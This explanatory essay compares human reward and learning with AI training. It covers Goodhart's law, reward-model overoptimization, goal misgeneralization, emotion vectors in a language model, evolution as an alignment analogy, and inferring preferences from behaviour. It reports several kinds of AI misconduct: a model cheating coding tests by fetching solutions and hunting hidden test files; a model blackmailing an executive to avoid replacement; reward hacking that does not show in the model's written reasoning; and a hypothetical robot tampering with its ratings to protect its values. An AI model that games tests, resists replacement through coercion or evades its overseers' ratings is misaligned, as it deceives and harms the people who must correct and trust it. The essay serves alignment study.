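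Gamblers are the nearest human case, since many return to a machine that has been lucky for them. Continued play should lower their overestimate of the machine, unless they do something else, such as explain away losses. In Redish's model of addiction, by contrast, each further dose increases the overestimate. A program that learns only from old records lacks the gambler's chance to correct an overestimate, because it never tries the action with the highest estimate and so never receives the lower reward.

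Critics for language models mostly avoid this fault because they estimate what the current model will achieve, without taking a maximum over possible actions. They can still predict impossible values. Qi and colleagues trained a critic to predict a reward that was always 0 or 1, and some of its predictions fell outside that range. Training was unstable until they constrained the predictions to lie between 0 and 1.

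Qi and colleagues found another fault that is easier to miss. The targets for training a critic often include its own earlier estimates, as in temporal-difference learning. In one run, the critic predicted these targets almost perfectly because it had learned to match its own estimates, yet the model's training was still unstable. Training improved when the researchers used the final reward as the target instead.

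### An error that never shrinks

Many versions of PPO rescale the credits in each batch so that their spread is always the same, which can act much like a corrupted learning signal. Once a model succeeds nearly every time, the true credits should shrink towards zero and learning should stop. But if the remaining credits are mostly noise of about +0.01 and −0.01, rescaling turns them into +1 and −1, and the model keeps making large changes in response to that noise.

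The surge in Redish's model always raises the drug's value, whereas rescaled noise pushes Qi and colleagues' model in both directions and spoils what it has already learned. The fault is also far easier to repair in software. When Qi and colleagues removed the rescaling, their model did better on problems it had not trained on.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. It matters in AI because developers often have to use a measure in place of what they want. For example, no simple program can check whether an answer is helpful, so developers ask people to compare answers and train a reward model to predict which ones people will prefer. The reward model then supplies the reward for training the language model.

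Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested what happens next in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimized answers against an imitator, the imitator's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For the simplest method, which produces many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true score followed this curve:

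true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the original model would write, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score is 1.6 when d is 2, peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and falls to zero when d is 10.

The answer with the highest score is often one that the scorer has overrated, just as the slot machine that has paid the most so far has often been lucky. A gambler who keeps playing that machine eventually learns its real payout. A model in training receives the score itself as its reward, so no later result corrects the overrating. Even if a critic predicted the score perfectly, the answers would still get worse, because the error is in the reward.

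Rich food is the closest human case. Sweetness and fat were good proxies for nourishment until manufacturers could test thousands of recipes and keep the ones that sold best. One difference is that the manufacturers do the optimizing, while the eater supplies the reward. In both cases, further experience doesn't reveal the mistake.

This kind of failure can also happen without a reward model. Programming tasks usually have automatic tests, and a model can learn to pass them without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The Decoder reported that during training, GLM-5.2 downloaded finished solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden test files. It did this more often than its predecessor. The developer, Z.ai, added a filter to flag suspicious commands and a second language model to judge them. When the second model found a shortcut, the system blocked it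 and returned dummy data so that training could continue. This blocked some ways of cheating, but passing the tests by any other trick still earned the same reward.

Z.ai saw more cheating in the same model in which it introduced the critic, but this doesn't show that the critic caused it, because longer tasks with more tools also give a model more chances to cheat. Shan and colleagues argue that value estimates are resistant to reward hacking because, in expectation, they don't change what the model is optimizing. This is an advantage over giving extra rewards for promising steps, which a model can learn to collect for their own sake. But it doesn't prevent cheating when the final reward is itself easy to get by cheating. An accurate critic would then raise its estimate as soon as the model found the hidden tests, which would reinforce the search that led to them.

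### A goal that fitted only the training

A learner can also get a perfect reward in training and then pursue the wrong thing elsewhere. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. The reward had always been for getting the coin, but during training, going to the end had earned exactly the same reward.

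This is goal misgeneralization, and Weingarten's rats are a fairly close match. They still drank milk at the buzzer when they were full. They had trained only while hungry, so they had no reason to distinguish "drink at the buzzer" from "drink at the buzzer if hungry". Unlike the program, the rats still got something they probably enjoyed.

*Reward Function Design* explains why the problem could be serious in a more capable machine. An agent that plans ahead must judge its plans by learned value, since the reward arrives only after it acts. Training brings the value function close to the reward function in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to an unfamiliar one, where the value estimate may be wrong. Normally the reward would then correct the mistake, but the correction would come too late if the agent had already copied itself out of the laboratory or rewritten its own reward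 function.

The same essay gives a human example. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug even though their reward function would score it as good, and some drinkers take disulfiram, which in effect edits their reward to fit their values. Most people would call this wise. The essay presents it from the viewpoint of a programmer whose agent now overrides the reward function the programmer wrote.

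The example is ambiguous because addiction brings years of misery, which the reward function also counts. Someone who refuses the drug may therefore be forecasting their total reward quite accurately. A more convincing case would be a person who refused the drug even though it would bring them more reward over their whole life.

Reward hacking and misgeneralization require different fixes. GLM-5.2 had learned to do what its reward function rewarded, so more training on the same tests would probably have made it better at cheating. The coin-seeking program could have kept its reward function but needed training on more varied levels.

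### Emotion concepts inside a language model

A finished language model may contain something like a value signal even without a critic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for one in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion.

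To test whether these patterns were related to preference, the researchers asked the model to choose between every possible pair from a list of 64 activities. From the choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74.

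The researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly, a technique called steering. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, an option that started level with its rival would then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and 15 per cent after the second. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that best predicted preference also had the largest effects on it.

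Steering also affected cheating. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failed attempt, spiked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Adding the "desperate" vector made reward hacking more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it rarer. Sometimes the added "desperate" activity led to cheating while the written reasoning remained composed, giving a reader no warning.

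In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had the means to blackmail the executive responsible. It used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering the model towards more "desperate" and less "calm" activity raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering it the opposite way reduced the rate to zero.

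The emotion vectors behave like a value signal in several ways. They differ mainly in valence, and the model's ordering of emotions from bad to good agrees closely with people's ratings. The vectors become active before the model acts, and changing them changes what it chooses. The "desperate" vector better fits Sutskever's other suggestion, that emotions modulate the value function. A state that makes risky options more attractive would favour cheating over giving up, while a low estimate of success doesn't by itself.

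Unlike a value function, the vectors come mostly from pretraining, because predicting what an angry customer will write next requires some grasp of anger. Post-training only adjusted when they become active. They also apply to anyone in the text, whereas a value function estimates the learner's own future reward. The "desperate" vector, for example, responded to the executive's frantic emails before it responded to the assistant's own position. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors follow whatever emotion matters to the current passage, although the model can look back at earlier text to recover what was going on.

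The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these are emotions even in a functional sense. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions, and these effects last for a while. They see none of this in Claude, where the computation for each token has a fixed structure. They are right that nobody has shown such changes. But a fixed structure can still give some inputs more weight than others, and a study that mainly measured choices and written answers could easily have missed this.

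Another objection is that the vectors may represent situations instead of emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that the stories about desperate characters are also stories about people with no good options left. Steering with "desperate" may only signal to the model that it has no good options. That would weaken the claim about emotions, but it would make the vector more like a value function, since a judgment that things are going badly is much of what a value function provides.

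### No stomach and no second helping

Sofroniew and colleagues think that language models probably represent hunger too, since people write about it. But even if a model has the concept of hunger, it has no blood sugar to keep steady, and its reward doesn't shrink as a need is met. In training, it gets the same reward of 1 for its ten-thousandth passed test as for its first. Fading hunger gives people at least a weak signal to stop eating, but a language model has no such signal unless a designer adds one.

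People also keep learning. Someone who moves to a new city and finds the bakery disappointing will soon stop going there. Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before releasing it, so a bad result can affect the rest of a conversation but not the next one. A goal that misgeneralized in training will therefore stay wrong until the developers notice and retrain the model. But a fixed model also can't become addicted through use. Smoking changes a person's brain and can strengthen the desire for another cigarette, whereas cheating on tests after release doesn't make a model more inclined to cheat on later ones.

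## Does the human case show alignment succeeding or failing?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers intended. The program that ran past the coin was misaligned, but it was harmless and easy to retrain. Nobody yet knows how a machine far more capable than people would behave in conditions absent from its training, so researchers look to an earlier case, usually humanity. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and those descendants now live in a very different world.

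### Oreos and birth control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw a pessimistic conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares explained it to podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Enjoying sweet and fatty food led ancient people to eat well, but once people had factories, the same enjoyment led them to Oreos and Doritos. Sex produced children until people invented contraception. Soares says that if selection had made people care about reproduction itself, they would compete for places in sperm banks and egg banks as hard as they compete for higher education.

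In Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book as making a more general claim, that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing that selection or training produced it. In that form, the claim would also apply to anybody's great-grandchildren, who will grow up in a world nobody has seen. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that great-grandchildren, unlike a machine, will inherit human reward circuits.

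Soares also imagines someone watching ancient humans with two theories in mind: that humans care about reproducing, or that they care about things that happen to go with reproducing and will invent birth control as soon as they can. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will leave more children, so seeing this favours neither. Soares thinks the same is true of seeing a chatbot be helpful most of the time, and that only odd cases can show which theory is right. He points to chatbots that fed users' delusions. When asked what to do for someone with symptoms of psychosis, the models answer that the person should get some sleep, yet in actual conversations some of them told users they were the chosen one.

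That example is less clear than Soares's argument needs. Developers had trained the models partly on users' approval, and flattery earns approval, so the models may have been doing just what their reward function rewarded. Soares admits that the line is blurry.

He is right that good behaviour in ordinary conditions proves little, but passing a wide range of unusual tests can prove more. If a system with the wrong drives would fail one such test in ten, its chance of passing fifty independent ones is about half a per cent. Some tests, however, aren't available in advance. An observer of ancient humans might have noticed them gorging on honeycomb, but could not have tested their response to the contraceptive pill, which didn't exist yet.

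### By what measure did selection fail?

People have been extremely successful at spreading copies of their genes, and *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* bases its optimistic case on that success. A few million people were alive before farming began, and more than eight billion are alive now. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that the supposedly misaligned drives made this increase possible by helping people build industrial civilization, and that a species more obsessed with babies might have ended up with a smaller population. A commenter replied that nobody could measure this, but that the number of babies people have is easy to measure, and is much better than chance and much worse than it could be. Women in more than half of all countries now have too few children, on average, to replace their generation.

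Artificial sweetener, which the book also uses as an example, gives the pessimists little support. As *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out, eating a lot of rich food is bad for health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories compensates for a drive that had gone wrong and brings people closer to what selection favoured.

In *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares considers the reply that people love their children, which sounds close to caring about genes. He answers that parents would still love their children even if the children gave up their genomes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection spreads traits, whatever molecule carries them, and that many people do want to pass on their traits. But adoptive parents love children who inherit none of their traits, so love for children doesn't depend on passing on genes or traits,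 though it usually helps genes spread.

Soares is right that people do not aim at fitness, but this doesn't mean selection did badly, since something can serve a goal very well without aiming at it.

Patel suggested to Sutskever that alignment could be judged by a different standard. He wondered whether it counts as a success that emotions still guide people strongly, even though they evolved in a totally different environment. In his example, the brainstem directs people to mate with somebody successful but can't recognize success. The cortex, the outer part of the brain that learns about the world, works out what success means today, and the person still pursues it, even if the sign of success has changed from skill at hunting to a medical degree.

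There is some evidence that the drive still serves its old function. Martin Kolk found in Swedish records that men born between 1940 and 1970 who earned more over their lives also had more children. The pattern was different for women born early in that period, so it isn't universal.

Patel and Soares are measuring different things. Soares compares fitness with what people find rewarding, and finds a gap that technology has widened. Patel compares an inherited drive with what people learn to pursue, and finds that the drive still shapes what they pursue. Both can be right, because a drive that stays strong in a new environment can lead people further from fitness, or from their own welfare, than one that had faded. For example, alignment succeeds by Patel's measure but fails by Soares's when someone works eighty hours a week for a promotion and never finds time to have children.

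### Genes build the teacher

The researchers Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope think the pessimists have chosen the wrong comparison. Selection changes the genes that build reward circuits and a learning system, rather than training the brain itself, and each brain then learns its values over a lifetime. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) describes how the members of each generation go through billions of steps of learning, then die, and almost everything they learned is lost. Selection only slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation.

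| Process | What it changes | How often it makes a change | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Once a generation | The genes |
| Learning in a lifetime | Connections in one brain | All the time | Only what others pick up |
| AI training | A network's parameters | After every batch of examples | All the parameters |

AI training resembles the middle row much more than the top one. A human genome would fit in about 750 megabytes, while a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so genes can't set each connection separately. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that natural selection's failure to give people one abstract goal is weak evidence about AI training, which adjusts a network's connections directly. A company would fail the way selection did only if it tried to align a machine by choosing just its general layout and learning rate.

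Pope's title refers to the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a moment when a machine's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour doesn't keep up. Pessimists take humanity's sudden rise as a precedent. Pope thinks it happened because people began to use culture to pass on what they had learned, so less was lost with each generation. AI training doesn't discard what a model has learned, so he sees no reason to expect the same leap.

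Turner and Pope think the useful human comparison is between a person's reward circuits and the values that person learns. This is easier to study than evolution, because people are learning values now and nobody can rerun human evolution. It also helps explain why people like ice cream. When a child eats ice cream, the reward circuits respond and the child comes to like it more. A learner whose reward circuits did not respond to ice cream would not have acquired the taste.

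Pessimists reply that their argument doesn't need evolution to match AI training closely. They use evolution to show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a mind that wants it, which even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts. Soares told Greenberg that selection differs from gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters, but that both improve a score in small steps, and that the human case went wrong in the way theory predicts. Pessimists also argue that explaining afterwards why people like ice cream is easy, but a designer has to know beforehand which unwanted things the reward function will reward, including things that don't exist yet. Advice not to reward bad behaviour assumes the designer already knows this.

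*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* offers a compromise, since developers, like breeders, have a result in mind and can keep checking for it. Starting in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut bred foxes solely for tameness, and within a few dozen generations they had animals that sought out human company. The foxes also developed floppy ears and piebald coats, which Belyaev and Trut hadn't selected for. The experiment is encouraging evidence that training could make an AI friendly, but no breeder has worked with an animal that understood the breeding programme, as an AI might understand its training.

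Turner and Pope are right about the structure, and their comparison is more hopeful than the pessimists'. People seldom end up caring about reward as such. They mostly care about the friends, work and places that have brought them reward, and few would agree to spend their lives in bed with an electrode in a reward centre. If a machine learned in the same way, rewarding it for honest work might give it a liking for honest work. But developers have to design the machine's rewards themselves, whereas a child starts out with reward circuits that natural selection has refined over hundreds of millions of years and that already make company and approval rewarding.

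### Rewards that evolved in a computer

Researchers can use simulations to study how selection arrives at a reward function. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a slow outer loop around a fast inner one. In the outer loop, death and reproduction accurately reflect how well an animal's way of life works, but they come far too late for the animal to learn from them. In the inner loop, pain and pleasure come quickly but are sometimes wrong. Over many generations, selection shapes what animals find painful and pleasant.

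Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned this into a definition in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Let r be a reward function, E an environment, and h the life history of a learner that pursues r in E:

best reward function = the r with the highest average fitness(h) over all the environments E

Fitness here is whatever the researchers decide to count. The learner never sees the fitness score and learns only from r.

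In one of their experiments, a simulated creature lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried many reward functions, and the best one took thirst into account as well as hunger, although thirst wasn't part of the fitness score. It led to higher fitness than a reward function that simply copied the score. A perfect learner would have worked out for itself that drinking would let it eat, but this limited one did better when the reward function penalized thirst from the start.

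A 2010 follow-up with Jonathan Sorg studied creatures with access to boxes that might contain food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a creature's life. The best reward function still rewarded opening them during that time, because creatures that had been opening boxes for its own sake were ready when the food arrived. If food had never arrived, they would have kept opening empty boxes.

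The follow-up also shows how a reward can suit only the conditions that produced it. Creatures could eat worms or use them as bait to catch fish, which were far more nourishing, but fishing took longer to learn. The best reward for eating a worm depended on how long the creature would live. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that worms add 1 unit of fitness a day from birth, while fishing adds nothing for 90 days and then 10 a day. A creature that lives 50 days should love worms, because it will die before it can fish. One that lives 200 days gets 200 units from worms and 10 × 110 = 1,100 from fishing. If lifespans suddenly rose from 50 days to 200, a creature that inherited the love of worms would end up with 900 fewer units than it could have had, even if its value function were perfectly accurate.

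In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman let reward functions evolve without searching for good ones themselves. Their simulated creatures lived among plants, trees and carnivores, and each inherited two small neural networks. One chose actions and kept learning, while the other stayed fixed for life and rated how good the creature's situation was. The creature treated any rise in this rating as a reward. Nobody specified which situations should rate highly, but creatures with helpful ratings tended to leave more offspring. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longer than those with only one.

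Selection left some bad judgments in place. Creatures could inherit both a tendency to run from carnivores and a judging network that rated carnivores wrongly. They ran before they could learn anything harmful, so the good reflex shielded the bad judgment from selection. Ackley and Littman also described "tree senility". Trees gave shelter, and creatures that inherited a liking for them could learn, if they lived long enough, to stay in the trees until they starved.

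These tiny worlds can't show how often real reward functions go wrong. But in Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiments, the gap between reward and fitness was an advantage, because it helped a limited learner in familiar conditions. Yudkowsky had made a related point years before in *Thou Art Godshatter*. A creature that ate only because it had reasoned that food helps reproduction would give up candy when candy became harmful, but selection could not easily produce such a powerful reasoner, so it produced creatures that like the taste. A developer who adds rewards for promising steps is making the same trade. The shielded judgments suggest that a faulty reward could go unnoticed as long as some other habit keeps the machine's behaviour good.

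### Refusing heroin

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Reward Function Design*, also considers a person's own reward and values. His clearest example of goal misgeneralization is a person who refuses an addictive drug.

Suppose a woman has watched heroin ruin her brother's life. She has never tried it, and from what she has seen, she values taking it at −3 and refusing it at 0. The first dose would bring a reward of 5. If she took it, the prediction error would be 5 − (−3) = 8. With a learning rate of 0.5, her estimate would rise to 1, and next time taking heroin would look better than refusing it. But because she acts on her current estimate, she never takes the first dose, and the estimate stays at −3.

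A recovering user with the same low opinion of heroin can also take naltrexone, which blocks the receptors that opioids act on. If a dose of heroin then brings a reward of 0, one lapse raises the estimate only from −3 to −1.5, and refusing still looks better than using. A drinker can take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. If a drink then brings a reward of −6, one lapse lowers the estimate from −3 to −4.5.

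Whether the woman is acting against her reward function depends on how steeply it discounts future rewards. Say the dose gives her 5 units now, but addiction would lose her 1 unit a day from tomorrow onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, those losses add up to 9 today, so the dose is worth 5 − 9 = −4 and her reward function favors refusing. With a factor of 0.8, they add up to only 4, so the dose is worth +1 and her values have led her to act against her reward function. She may also feel proud of staying clean. Byrnes thinks that people can get a reward just from imagining how others would see them, and in that case part of her motive for refusing heroin is another reward.

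The reasoning that is wise in the woman would worry the programmer of a robot. Suppose the robot gets its reward from an operator's ratings and has come to value finishing its work quickly. It learns that the operator plans to give low ratings for cutting corners, which would change what the robot values. If it reasons as the woman does, it will avoid being rated or tamper with the ratings, and it will regard this as looking after itself. Byrnes complains that when agents edit their own reward, it is hard to work out what they will end up trying to do.

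The ability to resist a reward in order to protect one's values is therefore good or bad depending on whether those values are a better guide than the reward. They are for people who refuse heroin, because the drug's reward is misleading. A programmer can't assume that a machine's values will be a better guide than its reward, and neither can its operator once the machine has started protecting those values.

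### How could genes specify a wish to be liked?

If people's inherited drives do count as a success, it would help to know how natural selection produced them. Sutskever told Patel that he finds this mysterious. A drive based on smell is easy to explain, because smells are chemicals and genes can wire a chemical sensor to the dopamine cells. But people also care a lot about their standing with others, which no sensor detects and the brain has to infer from faces, gossip and memories. Sutskever believes that this concern is innate, fairly recent in evolution and remarkably reliable, since even people with serious mental conditions tend to have it.

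He rejected his own suggestion that genes might specify a location in the brain and make whatever fires there feel important. Brain regions normally sit in roughly the same place in everyone, but when children have half their brain removed, the regions all end up in the remaining half. Patel added that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual areas, and he would be surprised if these people cared any less about being liked.

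Perhaps genes don't need to specify a concern for reputation. A baby gets food and warmth from adults who are pleased with it, so approval could gain value the way the kitchen did. Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s count against a version of this in which food alone gives approval its value, since infant monkeys clung to a soft cloth model even when a wire one supplied the milk. But skin can sense soft contact, so the experiments don't show how an animal could have an inborn concern for its reputation.

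In Asterisk, the former DeepMind neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains Byrnes's answer, which divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, builds a model of the world almost from scratch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly inborn and produces reflexes and rewards. It has its own crude sensory systems, such as the superior colliculus, which can detect faces and threats without the cortex, but it has no concepts such as "colleague" or "reputation".

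A set of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, connects the two subsystems. Marblestone gave Patel an example in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. A small dark thing skitters towards someone, and the steering subsystem makes them flinch. One predictor learns to anticipate flinches. It receives signals from all over the learning subsystem and strengthens its connections to those that tend to come just before a flinch. Some of these signals come from the person's concept of a spider, and because the predictor learns the connection, the genes don't need to specify where that concept will be. Later a friend says, "There's a spider on your back." Although nothing has skittered, the words activate the concept, the predictor responds, and the steering subsystem reacts much as it would to a real spider.

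This is more than an ordinary value function generalizing from one case to another. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes considers a spider that is nearby but out of sight. Suppose this situation starts with a value of −0.5 because it resembles seeing a spider. If the reward function responds only to visible spiders, every hidden one brings a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value shrinks to −0.25, then −0.125, and the person soon learns to deal with spiders by closing their eyes. If the predictor instead makes the steering subsystem issue a real punishment of −0.5 each time, the value stays at −0.5. The predictor could also unlearn its response, since the person sees nothing that would make them flinch. Byrnes avoids this by supposing that the steering subsystem can accept a prediction when its own sensory input doesn't contradict it.

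Shame would work in a similar way. Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake about another scientist's theory on a podcast and imagining that scientist listening. No gene refers to scientists or podcasts, but inborn responses to simple cues of friendliness and status, such as faces and voices, could have trained a predictor that now responds to the thought of an important person being annoyed.

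The model fits several findings. It explains why removing half the brain need not abolish social feelings, because a predictor can find its inputs wherever they develop. It also explains why salt-starved rats ran to a lever they had always avoided. A predictor of salty taste would respond to the lever, and a steering subsystem that registered the need for salt could override the rats' learned aversion to it. Marblestone cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect selection to have stored detailed instructions. But these regions also control hormones, breathing and body temperature, which might need many kinds of cells anyway.

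Catherine Dulac's laboratory has found cells in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and company attractive. This is evidence for an inborn social drive, but it doesn't show that learned ideas affect the drive through predictors.

A songbird's reward depends on something it has learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine cells respond to how close each note comes to the memory. When it sings to a possible mate, these error signals are suppressed and it performs the song as it currently knows it. But song is a narrow case, and birds may have special machinery for it that humans lack for reputation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cells, each sending signals to its own part of a learning centre. Many separate predictors would need this sort of wiring.

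Nobody has yet tested the central claim about human social desires. Marblestone thinks Byrnes has essentially answered Sutskever's question, but he also calls the theory "very speculative" and finds it hard to name the next experiment. He expects a proper test would need very large brain-mapping projects. It would be useful to find cells that predict a particular signal from the hypothalamus, silence them, and see whether an animal stops reacting to learned signs of danger or company while still reacting to actual danger or company.

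If Byrnes is right, the arrangement that lets old drives work in a new world also makes them easy to satisfy with the wrong thing. A predictor trained on smiles and friendly voices may respond to a rising count of likes, or to praise from a chatbot. By Patel's measure this is another success, because the cortex recognizes a modern form of approval and the person pursues it, even though they may be just as lonely afterwards.

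## What should a machine learn from people whose drives mislead them?

Someone who feels lonelier after an evening of collecting likes on a social media app may still open it the next night. A program that recorded only what people do would infer that this person enjoys the app. Shops and video sites learn about their customers in roughly this way, and some AI researchers hope to use a similar method for value learning, which means getting a machine to learn what people value and act on it. The best-known version is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour.

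### A bowl of crisps

Suppose a man passes a bowl of crisps every evening and takes some on 80 per cent of evenings. A standard model of choice assumes that people usually pick the option they value more, and do so more reliably the bigger the difference. If d is the value of taking the crisps minus the value of leaving them, then:

probability of taking the crisps = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

To get 80 per cent, d has to be the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, which is about 1.39. Under this model, the man prefers eating crisps, so a machine using the model to help him would keep the bowl full.

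But perhaps he would rather not eat them. Say he values eating them at −2 compared with leaving them, and the sight of the bowl adds a temptation of 3.39. The total is 1.39, so he still gives in on 80 per cent of evenings. A value of −5 with a temptation of 6.39 fits equally well, and so does a value of 1 with a temptation of 0.39. Ten more years of observations would make the estimate of 1.39 more precise, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from value and how much from temptation.

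Random slips would matter less, because they would tend to cancel out. Temptation biases choices in the same direction every time, so the model counts it as preference, and the more strongly a drive misleads someone, the stronger the preference the model infers. An inflated forecast, a craving and a real love of crisps could all produce the same 80 per cent.

Other behaviour may help the machine interpret the eating. If the man asks his wife to hide the bowl, most people would take this as a sign that he wants to stop, though he might enjoy crisps and ask only because he is embarrassed about his weight. The request is also behaviour, so the machine still has to decide whether the request or the eating is the better guide to what he wants.

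### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if a machine knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would still fit, because the machine could pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

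Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose among the many explanations of a person's behaviour by preferring the simplest, as scientists normally do, because some of the simplest are useless. One is that the man with the crisps wants nothing and just acts as he does. Another is that he is perfectly rational and wants exactly what he does at each moment, including leaving the crisps one evening in five. A third is that he is perfectly irrational and hates everything he does. Even a sensible explanation has an opposite that is about as simple, in which every reward changes sign and the planner seeks the worst outcome instead of the best.

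The sensible explanation of people's behavior is probably much longer than the useless ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but present it as a conjecture, not a proof. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. That length depends on the programming language, and the result fails in some contrived languages. More importantly, they show only that a machine needs some assumption about how people go wrong. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about who is acting against their own interests. Novels and advice columns are full of people who do things they wish they hadn't,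 so a language model trained on human writing has probably learned many of these assumptions, but someone still has to decide that the machine should rely on them.

A correct assumption about one bias may not be enough either. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, which means they are most impatient when a reward is close. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that such people's behaviour generally reveals too little about their reward function to identify the best course of action for them.

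### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Even so, a machine that expects people to be tempted can infer their preferences better than one that doesn't. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people walking through a small town to find lunch. In one example, Alice ignores the nearest branch of a doughnut chain, sets off for a vegetarian café, and turns into another branch of the same chain on the way. If she had only wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearest branch. Her route suggests that she meant to eat at the café but gave in to temptation on the way.

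In their model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. In this example, k is 1, lunch at the café is worth 12 and a doughnut is worth 5. The nearest doughnuts are three steps away, the second branch is four steps away and the café six. At the start, the café is worth 12 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.7 to Alice and the nearest doughnut 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second branch, a doughnut is worth its full 5, while the café, still two steps away, is worth 12 ÷ 3 = 4, so she goes in for a doughnut.

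Beth has the same tastes but knows how she will feel at that door, so she takes a detour of eight steps. This makes the café worth 12 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.3, still slightly more than the nearest doughnut. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive and Beth sophisticated. A model that left out temptation could only explain Beth's detour as chance or a liking for long walks.

They then considered someone who made three trips, getting doughnuts twice and going to the café once. A model without temptation inferred that this person preferred doughnuts. Their model, which included temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent (±7 points) also thought the person preferred the café.

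Neither figure is much better than chance, though three lunches may be too little evidence to justify more confidence. The test also has a more basic weakness, because it compares the model with other people's guesses and nobody knows what the imaginary walker really wanted. Nor do people always think of temptation. When another group saw a single trip and knew nothing about the walker, they more often suggested that the walker was wrong about which places were open or liked one of them better.

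### When longer visits mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies similar ideas to social media. It compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, although the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away.

Their user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each post has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each post, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. While that interest lasts, a post is worth v on average, and the user always gives up W, the value of doing something else with the time. This gives two averages for each visit:

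posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts the user is glad to see, and the second covers those they view because they can't stop. Let W be 1, v be 1.5 and q be 0.9, so the user is glad to see ten posts.

| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self | Posts viewed per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
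| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
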